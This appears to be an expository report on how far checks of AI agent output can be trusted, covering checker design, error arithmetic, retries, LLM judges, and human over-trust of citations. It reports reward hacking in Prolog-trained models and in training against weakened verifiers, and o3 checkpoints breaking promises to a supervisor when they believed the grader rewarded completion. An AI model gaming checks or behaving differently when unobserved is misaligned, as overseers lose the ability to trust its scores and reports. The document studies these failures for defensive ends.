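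The results support the rule that a checker must calculate the quantity it certifies, using inputs that the model can't change. To check a daily average, the weather service's checker should read the stored temperatures, not a list that the agent submits. If it reads the agent's list, it has the same flaw as a checker that looks up a consent field the agent fills in itself. Even when a checker follows this rule, the certificate covers only what the program's equations describe, and the checker still has to receive the right inputs.

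The physics program also made the models more useful. On 50 achievable goals, Gemini produced valid designs for 52% without the program and obtained certificates for 88% with it. Llama 3.3 70B went from 52% to 66%. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, obtained no false certificates on the 25 impossible goals, even with the version of the program that models could fool. But it reached no verdict on any of them, so the lack of false certificates isn't evidence that it was useful.

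### When the model does the work before calling the tool

A tool's result can also depend on numbers the model calculated itself. Suppose the model adds up 21 temperature readings in prose, gets 298, and uses a tool only to divide 298 by 21. The record will show that a tool returned 14.2, although the model calculated the 298 itself.

Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, found a small model doing something similar. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to solve GSM8K problems with Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the software works out what follows. The simplest reward scored the final answer, syntax and formatting. A fuller reward also favoured programs that expressed the reasoning in Prolog and penalised those that just stated the answer.

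The table shows results on 375 problems with up to 20 attempts each. A program counted as structured if it contained at least one arithmetic constraint and at least one rule besides the one that returns the answer.

| Instructions to the model | Reward | Correct answers | Structured programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason in numbered steps | Simple | 89.9% | 1.6% |
| State every number as a Prolog fact | Simple | 66.9% | 94.7% |
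| Review the reasoning before writing code | Simple | 88.5% | 1.3% |
| Review the reasoning before writing code | Fuller | 87.7% | 91.5% |

The most accurate version reasoned in ordinary language and used Prolog only for the last calculation, so an auditor could not check its reasoning by reading the program. Mellgren and colleagues call this *reward hacking* because the model earned the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They conclude that developers must trade accuracy against *auditability*, or how easily someone can check the system's reasoning.

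Judging by the last two rows, the trade-off can be small. With the same instructions, the fuller reward raised the share of structured programs by about 90 percentage points and led to three fewer correct answers out of 375. With only one attempt per problem, it led to nine fewer.

The test for structure only checks whether a program contains certain parts, so a structured program can still misstate the problem, but people can inspect its reasoning. The weather service could get the same benefit by having the agent pass the tool a reference to the stored readings and the rule for averaging them. The record would then cover the whole calculation.

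## How much error remains after checking

The chance that a checked output is wrong depends on how often the check passes bad outputs, how often it rejects good ones, and what share of outputs were bad before checking.

### The error rate among accepted outputs

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are bad, α the check's false accept rate and β its false reject rate. Of all outputs, a share *p*α is bad and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − β) is good and passes. The error rate among accepted outputs is therefore

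*p*α / (*p*α + (1 − *p*)(1 − β))

Suppose 8% of an agent's commands are bad, and a check accepts 28% of the bad ones and rejects 6% of the good ones. (StateMirror has roughly these error rates on suspicious tool calls.) The table shows what happens to 10,000 commands.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 224 | 576 | 800 |
| Good | 8,648 | 552 | 9,200 |
| Total | 8,872 | 1,128 | 10,000 |

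About 2.5% of the accepted commands are still bad. About half of the rejected commands are good, because good commands outnumber bad ones by more than eleven to one.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The check multiplies the odds that an output is bad by α/(1 − β), which here is 0.28/0.94, or about 0.3. If half the commands had been bad, the same check would have left an error rate of 23%. Halving the false accept rate would lower the 2.5% error rate to 1.3%, but eliminating false rejects would lower it only to 2.4%.

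False rejects do more harm when the system gets only one attempt. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed a coding agent whose repairs had been rated by a language model. With one attempt per bug, discarding the repairs rated more likely wrong than right cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

### Retrying until something passes

After a rejection, the harness can prompt the model to try again. If each attempt has the same chance *s* of being accepted, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts is accepted is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ, which approaches 100% as *N* grows. But every accepted answer has passed the same check, so the error rate among accepted answers doesn't change.

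Suppose a model gets a hard task wrong 95% of the time, and the check accepts all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then 48.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, no matter how many attempts the model makes.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 10 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| 50 | 51% | 48% | 1% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They tested it on short programming exercises, using the exercises' original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones. In many cases, a weaker model could not match a single attempt by a strong model, even with unlimited retries.

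They also scored each correct program as 1 point and deducted points for each wrong program that passed. With a deduction of 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test. When the deduction was large enough, the best policy was not to attempt the task.

In these experiments, the error rate among accepted programs rose with the number of attempts. The formula predicts a constant rate only when all tasks are equally difficult. In a mixed set, the easy tasks pass within a few attempts, and the hard ones that remain have a higher *p*. The error rate rose much more gradually for some models, so they could make more attempts before the risk outweighed the benefit.

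Differences in difficulty also make retrying less useful than average accuracy suggests. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B's attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems are correct 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. With thousands of attempts at each problem, it rises to 98%, but the most common answer is right only about 43% of the time.

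### Error rates that change with the model

A check's false accept rate also depends on the model whose output it checks. Iyengar found that the original tests for one set of exercises accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's wrong programs are probably closer to being right, so they fail on fewer inputs.

This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, which concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong rather than the share of wrong programs that pass. If Vicuna-7B were wrong 90% of the time and GPT-4o 10%, about 12% of Vicuna-7B's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of GPT-4o's.

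Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that works without an answer key, and whose false accept rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it checked became stronger. A rate measured on last year's model may therefore be far too low for this year's. If a checker gives a score, developers can reset the passing mark for each model, but they can't do this with a test that only passes or fails a program. Resetting the mark removed the effect in Iyengar's comparison of two Llama models.

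### When several checks multiply their protection

Suppose the 8,872 accepted commands go through a second check with the same error rates as the first. If the two checks' errors are independent, 7.8% of the original bad commands pass both (0.28 × 0.28), and the final error rate falls to about 0.8%. Together, the two checks also reject about 12% of the original good commands. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the error rate stays at 2.5%.

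Checks that look for different faults can let through fewer bad outputs than independent checks. If half of the bad outputs name a missing package and the other half fail a test, a registry lookup and the test each miss half, but together they catch them all.

However, combining checks does not help with a fault that none of them covers, such as a failure on five-hour gaps when the only test has a one-hour gap.

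Language models acting as judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined eight judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, roughly 15% of the answers would have been accepted by at least six judges, but a third were.

Asking for more verdicts made little difference. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Iyengar proves that, for a given task and unlimited attempts, extra verdicts make accepted answers less reliable exactly when they increase false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts, which means that α/(1 − β) in the odds formula rises.

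On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 attempts per question, this raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. Developers can find out which case applies by testing the judges on a small set of answers that people have already marked, as Iyengar recommends.

### Checks used as training rewards

Passing a check is weaker evidence of quality once developers have used that check as a training reward. Training makes passing outputs more common, including bad ones, so α, the share of bad outputs that pass, tends to rise. In the extreme case, the check accepts everything the model writes, so α is 1, β is 0, and the formula gives an error rate of *p*, the same as with no check.

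Models can learn to satisfy a check without doing the task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model against a deliberately weakened check, while an exact check scored the same work without affecting the reward. By the end, the model scored 0.940 on the weakened check, but its score on the exact check had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact check instead raised that score to 0.871. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that average reward can rise while performance on the intended task declines, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

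Flawed rewards don't always cause this much damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on ordinary test suites, which accept some wrong programs, with training on stricter ones. On average, the choice of suite had only a limited effect on new tasks, and the wrong programs that earned rewards did not become more common during training.

The kind of error seems to matter more than the number of errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger lead to a plateau or a collapse. Each flaw in the ordinary test suites rewarded a particular wrong program on a particular task, so the model may have had little to generalise from.

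Training with several checks requires a way to combine their results. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging them can hide a requirement that the model almost never meets. In one experiment, a program had to replace multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 11 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". Each number from 1 to 60 was a separate test.

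When the reward was the share of tests passed, the programs passed 98.07% on average but had only a 0.03% chance of correctly handling 33, the only number in the range that is a multiple of both 3 and 11. The researchers' method prefers one program to another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. After sampling the same number of programs, this method handled 33 correctly 99.28% of the time.

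The method also increased the share of programs that passed every test on two collections of ordinary programming exercises. It makes a model's output pass more of its checks, but it can't supply a requirement that none of them cover.

### Whether a model aims at the grader

A model that aims to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one that aims for the grader's approval, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

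The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They then gave each version coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
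|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared with harmless preferences about coding style when averaged over 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied among them. The percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which is a different version. But they show why a good score on a check can be ambiguous, since the later version would look very honest in a test that it believed rewarded honesty.

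### Keeping some checks out of training

Both problems are reasons to reserve some checks for measurement. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the fall in the true score was visible only because the exact check was not part of the reward. Stroebl and colleagues make a similar point about retrying. If they had used the same tests to select and grade programs, every accepted program would have counted as correct.

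The weather service could divide its complete temperature records into two sets. The agent could run the gap-filling test on the first set and revise its code until the errors were small. The engineer would keep the second set hidden from the agent and use it once, to measure how well the finished repair works. If the agent saw the result and revised its code again, the second set would have influenced the choice of repair, and the engineer would need a third set to measure the remaining error.

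Reserving a check means developers can't use it to improve the model directly, and it helps only if it detects faults that the training checks miss. Even then, a model that recognises the check as a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that seeks the grader's approval could do well on evaluations and behave differently when no grader is present.

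### Claims that no check covers

Many claims have no record to check them against. The weather service can test whether its repair gives the right average, but it can't look up whether the code will be easy to maintain or whether a forecast for next winter is correct.

Unchecked claims can account for most of the remaining error. Suppose the check from the first example covers 60% of an agent's claims, the other 40% go through unchecked, and 8% of each group are bad. About 4.9% of the claims that reach the user will then be bad, and 70% of those errors will come from the unchecked group. Even if the check never accepted a bad claim, the overall error rate would be about 3.5%.

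The error rate may also be higher among unchecked claims. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point to rapid progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. But when they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. These results are early, and they plan to repeat the trials with newer models. For now, a low error rate on checkable claims is weak evidence about the rest of an agent's work.

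A checker may also fail to flag a claim that it can't settle. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked articles based on data with the help of an automatic checker. The checker was right in 44 of 45 verdicts on sound claims but in only 12 of 29 on misleading ones, most of which it labelled as verified. It never correctly labelled the one claim that the data could not settle. The participants labelled that claim correctly in three of five cases, but they were only slightly better than the checker on misleading claims (15 of 29).

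### Whether citations and verdicts make readers check less

The reader is often the last check on an answer, and signs of earlier checking can make readers less careful. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and some of the citations were links chosen at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though they trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant ones.

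Participants checked a citation for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), even though hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. They trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations, possibly because checking exposed problems or because they checked answers they already doubted.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of links on a much larger sample of 4,927 US adults. Reference links raised trust in AI search results by about the same amount whether the links were valid or invalid. People who trusted the results more also spent less time evaluating them. Trust fell when coloured highlighting showed the AI's level of confidence, whether that level was high or low.

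An explanation from a second AI can have a stronger effect than a link. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had extracted from articles about conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation that, according to the instructions, came from a different AI that would check the answer. The last column is calculated from the acceptance rate and accuracy reported for each group.

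| What the group saw | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | about 60% |

About 21% of the answers that the third group accepted were wrong, compared with 11% for the group with the full article and 9% for the group with the paragraphs. However, the explanations were a poor check because the researchers had told the second AI to justify every answer, and it often justified wrong ones. A more impartial checker would probably mislead people less. Professionals might also be more careful than the participants, who were members of the public with no stake in the results.

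People who have tools for checking don't always use them well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some still relied too heavily on the chatbot. A few checked an answer by asking the same chatbot that gave it. There is little evidence from ordinary use. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of this research, notes that nearly every study measures whether people rely on an answer, but many don't measure whether they doubt or verify it.

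Language models can also rely too heavily on another tool's findings. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes from a code analyser and asked them to find security flaws. Notes that wrongly described code as safe lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The models tended to accept these notes but often disputed false alarms, which never significantly lowered accuracy. Having the model verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

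For the six-hour rule, these results support showing the engineer the relevant paragraphs of the paper rather than a "verified" label. If the service uses a label, it could state what was checked, for example "paper found in index; claim not checked". None of these experiments tested a label that specific, so its effect on readers is unknown.
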